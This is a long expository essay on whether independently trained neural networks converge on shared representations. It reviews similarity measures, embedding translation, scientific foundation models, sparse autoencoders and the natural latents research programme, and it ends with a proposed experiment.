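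*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) examines what "local" agreement means. It points out that the neighbour score measures only *which* inputs are close, while CKA also depends on *how* close they are. To separate this distinction from the one between local and global agreement, the paper takes each network and connects all the inputs into a tree with the shortest total length, then counts how many links two networks' trees share. This score still rises with ability after Gröger and colleagues' correction. The paper concludes that convergence extends to global structure, and that networks differ mainly in the distances between inputs.

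Both halves of this conclusion need some care. Every input's link to its single nearest neighbour belongs to the tree, and these links make up at least half of it, so two trees can overlap a good deal without agreeing on the large-scale layout. The test of distances is also very strict. It gives a shared link with lengths $D_A$ and $D_B$ the weight

$$e^{-|\log D_A - \log D_B|/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ now sets the tolerance. If two lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at $\tau = 1$, but less than 0.0001 at $\tau = 0.01$, and You and colleagues go down to $\tau = 0.0001$. Networks could agree on distances well enough for most purposes and still fail at the stricter settings.

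### Translation without a dictionary

A more practical test is whether one network's embeddings can be converted into another's. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents a method for doing this with text models that doesn't require any sentence to have been embedded by both.

This can work for the same reason that two unlabelled charts of the same stars can be lined up after one is rotated. The distances between stars are usually irregular enough to match the charts without knowing any star's name. The method, vec2vec, looks for a translation whose outputs are statistically indistinguishable from the second model's real embeddings, and it requires that translating an embedding there and back returns roughly the original. The translations work between models with different architectures and training data, well enough that someone with only the embeddings can extract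 information about the original documents.

This is stronger evidence than a similarity score, because chance agreement due to width or depth would not produce useful translations. But the paper's "strong" version of the Platonic hypothesis is narrower than the original, covering only networks with the same kind of input and the same training objective. Koepke and colleagues also found high agreement among such networks. The text on both sides also came from people, who mostly write about the same things.

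### Molecules, materials and proteins

Models of matter partly avoid relying on human descriptions. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take a molecule's formula as a string of letters, others take the positions of its atoms, and many were trained to predict energies and forces from physical simulations.

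On small molecules, models that take strings agreed with models that take atomic positions more than vision models had agreed with language models on a related measure. Protein sequence models agreed with protein structure models nearly twice as well as the best string and atomic-position pairs did on small molecules. Edamadaka and colleagues also estimated how many independent numbers each model's embeddings effectively use, and found about 5 for a dataset of small molecules and 8 to 10 for more varied datasets, with only modest differences between models. This fits the claim that small summaries exist, though a dataset of small, similar molecules wouldn't need a large summary anyway.

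Models that predicted the energies of materials more accurately had embeddings more similar to those of the best model, UMA. Edamadaka and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are converging on a common representation of physical reality. Shared training data could also explain the trend. UMA and many of the other good models were trained on data that included the dataset the test materials came from. Training on this dataset would make a model both more accurate on the test and more similar to UMA. This explanation fits less well within families of models that differ mainly in size, where the same trend appears.

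The model MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules very well but had little in common with the other good models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that it is stuck on a solution that won't generalise. It does score much worse than a rival on a broader test. Without such independent evidence, this explanation would make the claim of convergence impossible to refute, since anyone could dismiss a successful model with unusual concepts as not general enough.

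The most useful result comes from testing materials models on large molecules unlike anything in most of the models' training data. Nearly all of the models performed badly, and their embeddings contained nearly the same information. Networks can therefore agree because they fail to capture the same things, so agreement alone is not a sign that their representations are accurate.

### Comparisons with brains

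Brains are an important test because evolution and experience shaped them by a different process from network training. Researchers typically show people the same pictures or sentences they give a network, then try to predict the recorded brain activity from the network's embeddings. Huh and colleagues review several studies that found substantial agreement. They mention two explanations from this work, one emphasising how general a network's representation is and the other its training data.

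These comparisons have the same statistical problem as the others, probably more severely, because an embedding with thousands of numbers has a lot of freedom to fit a few hundred recordings. Gröger and colleagues cite work showing that such fits can exaggerate the agreement, and that the choice of measure can change which network looks most like a brain.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a sharper test. If greater scale and ability push networks towards an ideal representation that brains share, then whatever makes networks' representations more similar to one another should also make them more similar to those in brains. A factor that increased only the similarity between networks would suggest that they are converging on a representation that brains don't share.

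Even strong evidence that separately trained networks converge would leave many possible kinds of minds untested. Human brains and language models have very different hardware, but they aren't independent cases, because the models learned from human writing.

### Same answers, different solutions

The clearest contrary evidence comes from networks small enough for researchers to work out how they function. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda trained such networks on *group operations*. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as adding hours on a clock or shuffling five cards. Given two operations, each network had to output the result of doing one after the other.

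Addition on a clock with 13 hours shows what they found. A network can place each number $a$ at the angle

$$\frac{2\pi k a}{13}$$

on a circle and add numbers by adding their angles. Any whole number $k$ from 1 to 12 works, and if mirror images count as the same, there are six different arrangements. With $k = 1$, the neighbours of 0 are 1 and 12, as on an ordinary clock. With $k = 5$, they are 5 and 8.

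The networks in the study nearly always used a method of this general type, which group theory extends to card shuffles and other cases. But networks varied between training runs in which of the possible arrangements they learned and in what order. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda called this mixed evidence for universality, since only the family of solutions was predictable, not the specific solution.

Later research has complicated the description of the method. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Dashiell Stander and colleagues, 2023) examined similar networks that had learned to combine shuffles of five or six cards, and concluded that they rely on smaller groups within the group of all shuffles. *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found further structure that brings the two accounts closer together. It used this explanation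 to prove that 45% of the networks trained on shuffles of five cards were at least 95% accurate. Since experts can disagree about the mechanism of a tiny network on a purely mathematical task, claims that two large networks share a mechanism need very good evidence.

The clock also reveals what similarity scores can miss. The networks with $k = 1$ and $k = 5$ give the same answers by the same method, and each one's embedding determines the number exactly. Yet if we ask for two neighbours, they share none, and their CKA is also zero. (Real networks usually combine several values of $k$, so their scores would be less extreme.)

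Two networks that work differently can also get a high similarity score. For example, the network that tells cows from camels by the grass could group ordinary test pictures in the same way as one that recognises the animals. Similarity scores therefore depend on the test inputs as well as the networks, and they can't establish that two networks work the same way.

Huh and colleagues can reply to the group experiments that they predict convergence only for systems that have to do many different tasks, since each further task rules out some of the remaining solutions. Adding hours is a single task with several equally good solutions, so training need not lead different networks to the same one. The reply is fair, but it makes convergence depend on few solutions working well for all the tasks, and nobody has shown this for the tasks that large models learn.

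### Three explanations

Networks might agree because the world has a structure that any good learner will find. They might agree because people made all the data, choosing what to photograph and how to describe it. Or they might agree because engineers build and train nearly all of them in the same way. Each explanation predicts something different in at least one of these cases:

| Comparison | Structure in the world | Shared human-made data | Shared architecture and training |
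|---|---|---|---|
| Same data, very different architectures | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
| Same architecture, one network with human-made data and one without | Agree about whatever both have observed | Disagree | Agree |
| Good networks on inputs unlike their training data | Agree, if they have learned general laws | Agree less | Agree within each architecture |

The original comparison of vision and language models separates these explanations less well than it seems to. The pictures and captions were very different, but the networks on both sides were *transformers*, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, and people had written each caption for its picture. Any of the three explanations could account for agreement on broad categories.

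Huh and colleagues argue that networks converge because few solutions work well for many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to reach the best one, and networks tend toward simple solutions. The first argument depends on the world's structure, but the tendency toward simplicity could come from the way people build networks. They also acknowledge that researchers often try to imitate human thinking, and that some designs run better than others on the available chips.

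Networks don't need identical training data to develop similar representations. Huh and colleagues describe an experiment by Lenc and Vedaldi in which the first layers of a network trained to recognise objects fed into the later layers of one trained to recognise places. With a simple adjustable connection between the two parts, the combined network still worked well. It worked better when the parts were joined at the early layers, which detect edges and similar patterns, than at the later ones. This counts against the idea that networks agree only when they have memorised the same examples. But both datasets contained photographs taken by people, and both networks had the same general design, so the experiment doesn't help to choose between the three explanations.

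The materials models come closest to a real test of whether data or architecture makes networks converge. On familiar materials, models with different architectures and the same training data agreed more than models with the same architecture and different data. On unfamiliar large molecules, the models with the same architecture agreed more. The first result is strong evidence that architecture isn't the main cause of convergence on familiar inputs. The second suggests that architecture matters more than data on inputs the training data don't cover.

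Neither result supports a simple version of the first explanation. The same physical laws apply in every materials dataset, so models that had learned those laws should agree regardless of which dataset they were trained on. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that current models are limited by their data and have not yet learned a universal structure. A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis can reasonably answer that better models will learn one. The trend within model families gives this some support, but Koepke and colleagues' results for language models are a reason not to extrapolate such trends too far.

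These experiments also don't rule out the sceptics' argument from scale, that networks share concepts because they share a human niche. Simulations of atoms contain no captions, but people chose the materials and the approximations in the calculations. To test the argument, researchers could train two architectures on two sources that cover the same places, such as photographs that people chose to take and footage from cameras that point in random directions. If the networks grouped new scenes alike whichever source they had learned from, human selection could not be the reason. The experiment should also vary the networks' task, because the group operations show that data and architecture together don't always determine the solution.

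Some philosophers think similarity scores couldn't settle the matter. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the *disjunction problem*, which asks what makes a state represent one thing and not another that usually occurs with it. A state that responds to horses and also to cows on dark nights might represent "horse" or "horse or cow on a dark night". Correlations fit both answers, even if two networks share the response. The paper recommends looking at how a system uses the state in a task. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but rejects the inference that they converge on an external reality, partly on the grounds that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations could not converge to it. This objection seems mostly about wording, since networks could still converge on a *model* of that distribution.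 The disjunction problem is more serious, because alignment researchers need to know whether an AI's concept matches theirs in unusual cases.

### What convergence says about redundancy

The theory of natural latents would measure agreement between two networks by how many bits of uncertainty about one network's concept remain once the other network's state is known. None of the measures above comes from this theory. Similarity scores mostly measure the form in which networks store information. For the two clocks with $k = 1$ and $k = 5$, the remaining uncertainty is zero, which is perfect agreement by the theory's standard, but both similarity scores are at their minimum. Translation and joined networks are closer to the theory, since they test whether one network's state can supply the information another network uses. But they don't test whether that information is available from several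 separate parts of the world, or whether it explains what those parts have in common.

A vision model that sees only a picture and a language model that sees only its caption can't share more information about the scene than the picture and caption share. An object's broad category can usually be recovered from both, while its pose may appear only in the picture. The redundancy hypothesis would therefore predict agreement on categories, but almost any theory would predict that a language model can't represent a pose nobody has mentioned. The long captions are a better test because they supplied many of the missing details. The networks still arranged the pictures differently, which suggests that networks may share information without sharing its form.

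Huh and colleagues' mathematical model makes the relationship clearer. Their learner sees two observations and has to tell whether they occurred close together in time or whether someone picked them independently. They prove that, under suitable conditions, the similarity between the ideal learner's embeddings of $a$ and $b$ is

$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)} + c$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability of seeing both together and $c$ is a constant. Averaged over pairs that do occur together, the logarithm is the mutual information between the two observations. If pictures and text each record every event without loss, ideal learners of both kinds arrive at the same similarities. Real pictures and captions don't meet that condition, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge.

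In the example of the box that contains either two dice numbered 1 to 6 or two numbered 7 to 12, two results from the same pair, such as 2 and 5, occur together with probability 1/72, and each has probability 1/12 alone. The ratio of the joint probability to the product of the individual ones is 2, so the formula gives a similarity of 1 bit for every such combination. Results from different pairs never occur together, so the learner should make their similarity as low as it can. The similarities thus depend only on which pair each result comes from, and the natural latent is which pair was in the box. The same holds for every exact natural latent $\Lambda$, because the ratio is $1/P(\Lambda)$ when both observations imply the same value of $\Lambda$ and zero when they don't.

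So where an exact natural latent exists, an ideal learner of this type will find it and ignore everything else. The formula works just as well when there isn't one. For Carol's two batches of coin flips, none of the obvious latents was natural to within a tenth of a bit, yet the ratio is well defined for every combination of results, and two ideal learners would agree on it exactly. Networks could therefore converge perfectly in a world with few natural latents, just by learning the same statistics.

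## Whether natural latents can be found inside a trained network

Agreement between networks therefore doesn't test the theory. A test would involve choosing particular observables, computing a latent over them, measuring how well the latent mediates between them and how well each one reveals it, and then looking for that latent in a network's internal activity. Nobody seems to have published all of these steps for a trained network. Some obstacles are technical. Another is that the theory measures the amount of information in bits and doesn't specify what form the information takes.

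### Information that nobody can read

A *one-way permutation* is a function $f$ that scrambles strings of, say, 256 bits. No two strings have the same scrambled version, so no information is lost. A computer can scramble a string almost instantly, but as far as anyone knows, no feasible method can unscramble it. If $X$ is a random string, the mutual information between $X$ and $f(X)$ is 256 bits, the maximum possible. Chan, Lang and Jenner used this example to argue that information theory alone can't express what people mean by saying two minds have the same concept.

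The translation theorem has the same gap. Suppose the two observables are identical copies of a random string. Alice's latent is the string, and Bob's is the scrambled version. Hers is an exact natural latent, and his is an exact mediator because it determines both copies. By the theorem, Bob's latent leaves no uncertainty about Alice's, but nobody could compute hers from his.

Even when a latent has only a few possible values, Bob can't always find it by scrambling each value in turn and making a table, because a single bit can be hidden inside a larger state. Suppose Bob's state contains $f(Z)$ for some random string $Z$, together with Alice's yes-or-no answer, which is reversed if a secret bit computed from $Z$ is 1. Cryptographers know how to choose the secret bit so that $f(Z)$ determines it but nobody can guess it better than chance. Bob's state then determines Alice's answer but doesn't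 help him find it.

Trained networks are unlikely to encrypt their concepts, and whatever a network uses must be in a form that its later layers can process. In practice, concepts are more likely to be too easy to find. If a network's first layer preserves all the information in a picture, then it contains the information for every concept that the picture determines, just as the image file does. A search that measures only the amount of information will therefore find the concept of a dog in almost any large network, including an untrained one, so a positive result is not very informative.

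### Counting only usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) proposes a measure of information that depends on what an observer can compute. The observer is represented by a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, such as all linear ones or all networks of a certain size. $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the average surprise at $Y$, in bits, for the best predictor in the family that doesn't see $X$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y|X)$ is the same for the best one that does. The usable information is $H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y|X)$, the number of bits by which seeing $X$ reduces the average surprise. If the family contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) illustrates the difference between usable and mutual information with models that can learn to translate English into French. Encrypting the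 English sentences makes their information about the French ones unusable to these models, and decrypting them makes it usable again.

Usable information can therefore increase along a chain, which ordinary information never does. For example, the results of two fair coin flips determine whether the coins match, but a predictor that only adds up weighted inputs can't do better than guessing, so the usable information about the match is zero. If a layer of a network computes the answer and stores it as a separate number, the same predictor can use that number, and the usable information rises to one bit. Usable information is much closer than ordinary information to what researchers mean when they say that a network has learned a concept.

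The theorems don't carry over automatically to usable information. The telephone theorem relies on the rule that information about the start can't increase, but usable information can. The proof that a mediator determines a redund relies on the symmetry of mutual information. Usable information isn't symmetric, since predicting $f(X)$ from $X$ is easier than predicting $X$ from $f(X)$.

It still looks possible to restate the translation theorem in terms of usable information. In the example of the two copied strings, Bob's scrambled latent is no longer a mediator if only usable information counts, because someone who has it still learns a lot about the second copy by seeing the first. More generally, suppose Bob could use $X_2$ to find the value of Alice's latent, and then drop every prediction about $X_1$ that doesn't fit that value. If this hardly improves his predictions, he must already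 have been predicting the right value of the latent. The argument works only if the family $\mathcal V$ includes the predictor that makes this correction, and simple families such as the linear predictors generally don't include it. There doesn't seem to be a published theorem of this kind.

Wentworth and Lorell worked out a version of their theory in 2024 for *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised form of prediction that weights every possible program by its length. This version still doesn't account for how long a program takes to run. A program that unscrambles $f(X)$ by trying every input is only a few lines long, but it can take a very long time to finish.

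*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) considers every program that can model some data within a time limit $T$, and picks the one that minimises the program's length plus the bits still needed to specify the data. That program's length is the *epiplexity*, the amount of structure an observer with that much time could use. The remaining bits are the *time-bounded entropy*, which looks random to such an observer. A string of fair coin tosses has almost no epiplexity and a lot of time-bounded entropy.

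This measure limits the time needed to use a model, but not the time needed to find one. In the earlier example of paired files that agree on a sum over secret positions, a program that lists the positions needs up to 100,000 extra bits and saves 0.92 bits per pair. With more than about 109,000 pairs, the best program includes the list, so the measure counts the positions as structure even though no learner could feasibly discover them. The measure also gives a total for the whole data set, whereas the translation theorem depends on what two particular parts have in common.

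### Estimating the errors

Even in ordinary bits, the errors are hard to measure inside a network. A layer's activity is a list of hundreds or thousands of decimal numbers, and two different pictures almost never produce exactly the same list. If a researcher records the lists for 60,000 pictures and counts how often each one occurs, each occurs once, so it appears to determine the picture's label perfectly, and would appear to do so even if the labels were assigned at random.

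*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (David McAllester and Karl Stratos, 2020) proves that without assumptions about the distribution, no method, however sophisticated, can reliably certify much more than $\log N$ bits of mutual information from $N$ samples. For 60,000 pictures the limit is about 16 bits, and the two halves of an ordinary photograph may well share more.

The two conditions for a natural latent differ in how easy they are to check. Researchers can show that one observable reveals a latent by training a predictor. If the predictor's average surprisal is 0.1 bits, the true uncertainty about the latent given that observable is at most 0.1 bits. Mediation requires showing that two observables share nothing further once the latent is known, and a predictor that finds nothing may be too weak. Almost any method would miss the dependence between the files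 with the secret positions, for example. So researchers can use predictors to confirm a redund or refute a mediator, but not to confirm a mediator. Usable information helps because it requires only that a given kind of predictor can find nothing further. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* also shows that usable information can be estimated from samples with statistical guarantees.

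Researchers usually don't know the latent in advance either. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* constructs a candidate by redrawing every variable once. If some latent of three or more observables meets both conditions to within $\epsilon$ bits, the redrawn variables have a redundancy error of at most $16\epsilon$ bits. That error is 2.13 bits for the 24 noisy measurements, so no latent of that system can meet both conditions to within 0.13 bits.

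The result depends heavily on the redundancy condition. If the evidence has to be available from any 23 of the 24 measurements, instead of from any single one, the error falls to 0.03 bits. For pictures, an image generator that fills in missing areas could redraw the patches, but the errors would then apply to the generator's pictures and not necessarily to real ones.

### Choosing what to observe

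If the observables are the top and bottom halves of a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit doesn't fully meet the conditions for a natural latent. It can't always be recovered from each half, because the bottom halves of a 3 and a 5 can look the same. It also doesn't account for everything the halves have in common, because both show the slant of the writing and the thickness of the pen. Chan and colleagues expected the smallest mediator over such pictures to be the digit together with some information about style. With other observables, such as three pictures of the same digit by different people, the mediator doesn't include style.

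*Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, a 2026 introduction to natural latents, points out that language models have mostly observed text that people wrote, so any natural latents they learn are natural latents of text. For this reason, Wentworth thinks interpretability researchers should mostly study networks that process images. He argued at the end of 2024 that a statistical pattern connecting the words "human" and "dog" has a complicated relationship to actual humans and dogs, while a pattern in photographs has a simpler one.

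Other researchers disagreed with Wentworth in the comments. One argued that people think about chairs, not pixels, and that text has already gone through much of the processing needed to get from pixels to chairs. Wentworth answered that this processing is the main thing he wants to understand. Another critic thought that networks probably learn in much the same way from any rich data. This seems right for questions such as why networks develop separate modules. But a test of natural latents needs observables that people and networks could both have, and photographs meet that condition better than text.

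One could also choose parts of the network itself as observables. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (2025) describes earlier findings that wide networks form groups of nearly identical neurons, and that a random sample of a layer's neurons often does almost as well on a task as the whole layer. This resembles the redundancy condition, but it doesn't show redundancy in the world, because a network could copy a fact that appears only once in the world to a thousand neurons. The experiments also didn't measure mediation, so they don't establish that anything is a natural latent, even over the neurons.

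### Splitting a summary into concepts

Even if a researcher computes everything that the parts of a scene have in common, the result is one large summary that still has to be divided into concepts. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* calls this problem *factorization*. Balls fly through the air in one piece, but many other objects do too, so it probably makes little sense to store that fact under "ball". An orange could be a kind of fruit or a kind of ball. The world may strongly favour certain divisions because they allow better compression, or each mind may make up its own.

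The usual tool for dividing up a network's activity is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activity from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hoped that these features would be the network's real concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained several autoencoders on the same activity, changing only the random starting values. For one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. An older autoencoder design gave more stable features than the newer one they tested.

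The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that larger autoencoders contained some features that smaller ones had missed altogether. They also trained another autoencoder on the 49,152 features of a large one, and found that 2,304 simpler components accounted for a little over half of the variation among them. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into components for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

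Choosing the autoencoder design carefully can reduce the instability. In a 2025 position paper on feature consistency, Xiangchen Song, Aashiq Muhamed and colleagues did this and reported an average match of 0.80 (where 1 is perfect) between autoencoders with different starting values.

These results don't refute the theory of natural latents, because the autoencoders weren't designed to find mediators or redunds. Wentworth regards sparse features as one common type of pattern and doubts that they cover every type. But the results give reason for caution about claim 1b, that natural abstractions form a discrete set. Autoencoders that rebuild the same activity about equally well contain nearly the same information, so most of their differences must be in how they divide it. Theorems that match one complete summary with another allow such differences, as with the two librarians whose files contained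 the same facts in different combinations.

### The programme's own experiments

Wentworth planned from the start to build a measuring instrument, described in 2021 as a "thermometer of abstraction", that would reliably find the abstractions in a system and present them in a standard format. *The Pragmascope Idea* explains what such an instrument requires. A thermometer works because temperature predicts how very different things will warm or cool when they touch. An instrument for abstractions would similarly need many kinds of mind to converge on the same summaries, so it depends on the hypothesis it is supposed to test. This isn't necessarily a vicious circle, since physicists improved thermometers and the theory of heat together, but it makes early failures hard to interpret.

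*The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022) counts an image experiment as a success. In it, Wentworth looked for information that mattered at a distance within a small network trained on handwritten digits. He had set a low bar, later saying that he had only wanted to move any part of the picture in any natural way.

He decided he had learned enough from these experiments and went back to theory. In the update, he acknowledged that fast progress in theory alongside slow progress in practice can be a sign that a theory is losing touch with reality, but he wasn't worried yet. His next step was to implement the algorithms implied by his new proof about exponential families, but the proof turned out to be wrong.

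The most ambitious attempt came in late 2023 and early 2024, after natural latents had solved the problem of approximation. Wentworth and Lorell spent three or four months on an image editor. They tried to find natural latents in the internal activity of a standard image generator, so that a user could change something meaningful, such as the position of one person's head, without changing the rest of the image. At every step they tried the easiest and crudest method, hoping that it would either work or show them what was missing. It didn't work very well, and they learned little from the failure. Wentworth later said that the results were about as good as those of 2022, but measured against a much higher bar. He and Lorell now consider the project "a pretty major mistake".

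They also spent several weeks on fluid mechanics. In *… Wait, our models of semantics should inform fluid mechanics?!?*, Wentworth claims that every kind of structure that is natural for describing a flow should be a kind that language can express, such as with nouns, verbs and short phrases. He says that finding an exception would disprove at least one version of the hypothesis, a version he thinks is probably true. Researchers in the programme rarely name a result that would count against it, as he does here. But the project has produced nothing notable so far, and it would be difficult to agree that no phrase could express a given structure.

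*The Plan − 2025 Update* calls natural latents arguably the only rigorous foothold on the problem to date, but says the main focus is now finding the next one. One approach is to train networks with different architectures on images or video of physical systems, and look for regularities in how patterns in the data end up inside the networks. Ideally, researchers would learn how networks represent structure before knowing what structure the world contains, then use the networks to find out. Wentworth and Lorell describe this side of the work as wide open. They think something like singular learning theory is probably necessary for it, but that it doesn't answer the main question.

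*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), written by a newcomer to the field, argues that work on natural latents relies on a few convenient examples, such as gases and biased coins, and connects them too loosely to the mathematics. It proposes checking each new idea against a fixed list, as programmers test software: balls in general and a particular ball called Bluey, oranges, a volume of gas, dogs in general and a particular dog called Fido, monogamy, and consciousness. Readers suggested adding honesty, and also chairs, which look very different from one another and may share little except that one person can sit on them. The list is useful because it includes cases where the theory could fail, but nobody has yet published errors in bits for its entries.

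### Was it too early to test?

Chan, Lang and Jenner complained in 2023 that there had been no major experiments, more than three years after the work began and almost two years after Wentworth had announced a project to test the hypothesis. They pointed out that interpretability researchers were already learning about universality without the theory. They also sketched an experiment that would train a model of handwritten digits, optimise a function of each picture to keep as little information as possible while making the pixels independent, and check whether the result corresponded to digits and writing styles. They listed several problems with this experiment, including that it involves 784 independence conditions, one for each pixel, and that the function might store the right information in an unreadable form.

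Wentworth replied that he had plenty of informal evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis. He was still unsure about some details, but he thought these were exactly the ones where it is hard to know whether an experiment measures the right thing. He ran experiments when they helped him find the answer and saw little value in running them to impress others.

He was partly right. The definitions available in early 2023 could not handle approximation, and he and Lorell replaced them within a year. Carefully measuring how much information survives endless resampling would have been largely wasted effort, because the exact amount is zero in most finite systems.

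But the reply is less convincing as a defence of what happened next. The image editor tested a chain of guesses about the theory, the algorithm and the generator, so its failure didn't show which guess was wrong. When it is hard to know what an experiment measures, the remedy is a smaller experiment with a known answer. The main definition has been precise enough for one since late 2023, but almost three years later neither the programme nor anyone else has published a measurement of both errors for a latent inside a trained network. The nearest independent attempt is the April 2026 experiment on condensation, which scored features from language models but used a different theory's criterion. The lack of measurements may be partly because few people work on the subject. The *Shallow Review*, an online survey of alignment research, puts the number at the equivalent of one to ten full-time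 researchers.

### A test the theory could fail

An experiment could count against the argument that training favours natural latents, though not against the translation theorem, which is a mathematical result. Wentworth and Lorell expect a system to track redundant information if it has to keep working when some of its inputs are missing. A small artificial world would be enough to test this.

The observables are three separate regions of a computer-generated picture. Each picture shows 18 independent yes-or-no facts as small marks. Nine are *shared*, and each appears once in every region. The other nine are *private*, three to a region, and each appears three times in its own region. Every fact therefore has three marks and is equally easy to see. The program that draws the pictures gets one mark in a thousand wrong.

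The latent is the set of nine shared facts. The regions are independent once the shared facts are known, so the mediation error is zero. Observing one region leaves 0.011 bits of uncertainty about each shared fact, so the redundancy error is about 0.1 bits in total. Because the researcher builds the world, they don't need to estimate these errors or argue about the observables.

A network then receives each picture with one region blanked out at random. It has to encode the picture in nine binary units and redraw the whole picture from them, including the missing region. The part that redraws doesn't receive the location of the missing region. Nine units can store only half of the facts, and the best choice is the nine shared ones, because a private fact is unavailable whenever its region is blank. The units have 512 possible states and the latent has 512 possible values, so counting over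 ten million pictures is enough to measure the remaining uncertainty to within a few hundredths of a bit.

A network that makes the best choice leaves about 0.1 of the 9 bits uncertain, while one that stores nine facts at random leaves 4.5 bits uncertain on average. The researcher should fix the thresholds in advance and train several architectures, with, say, twenty networks of each. The argument passes if most networks of every architecture leave less than 1 bit uncertain. It fails if most leave 4.5 bits or more, even though the conditions were designed to suit it. Results in between would show that the pressure has only a weak effect.

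Passing this test would be modest evidence, since this world contains a clean natural latent and puts strong pressure on the network to use it. A harder version would blank out a region in only one picture in ten, leaving each private fact visible 97% of the time. If the networks then store no more shared facts than networks trained only on whole pictures, training may need much stronger pressure than most real systems face before it favours natural latents.

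The redrawing part can work equally well with any relabelling of the 512 states, so a network could store all nine shared facts without any unit corresponding to one of them. The researcher should therefore also count how many of the facts can each be read from a single unit in these same networks, and check whether that number is similar across architectures. If the networks store the facts but encode them differently each time, the theory would correctly predict what they learn but would be of little help in interpreting them.
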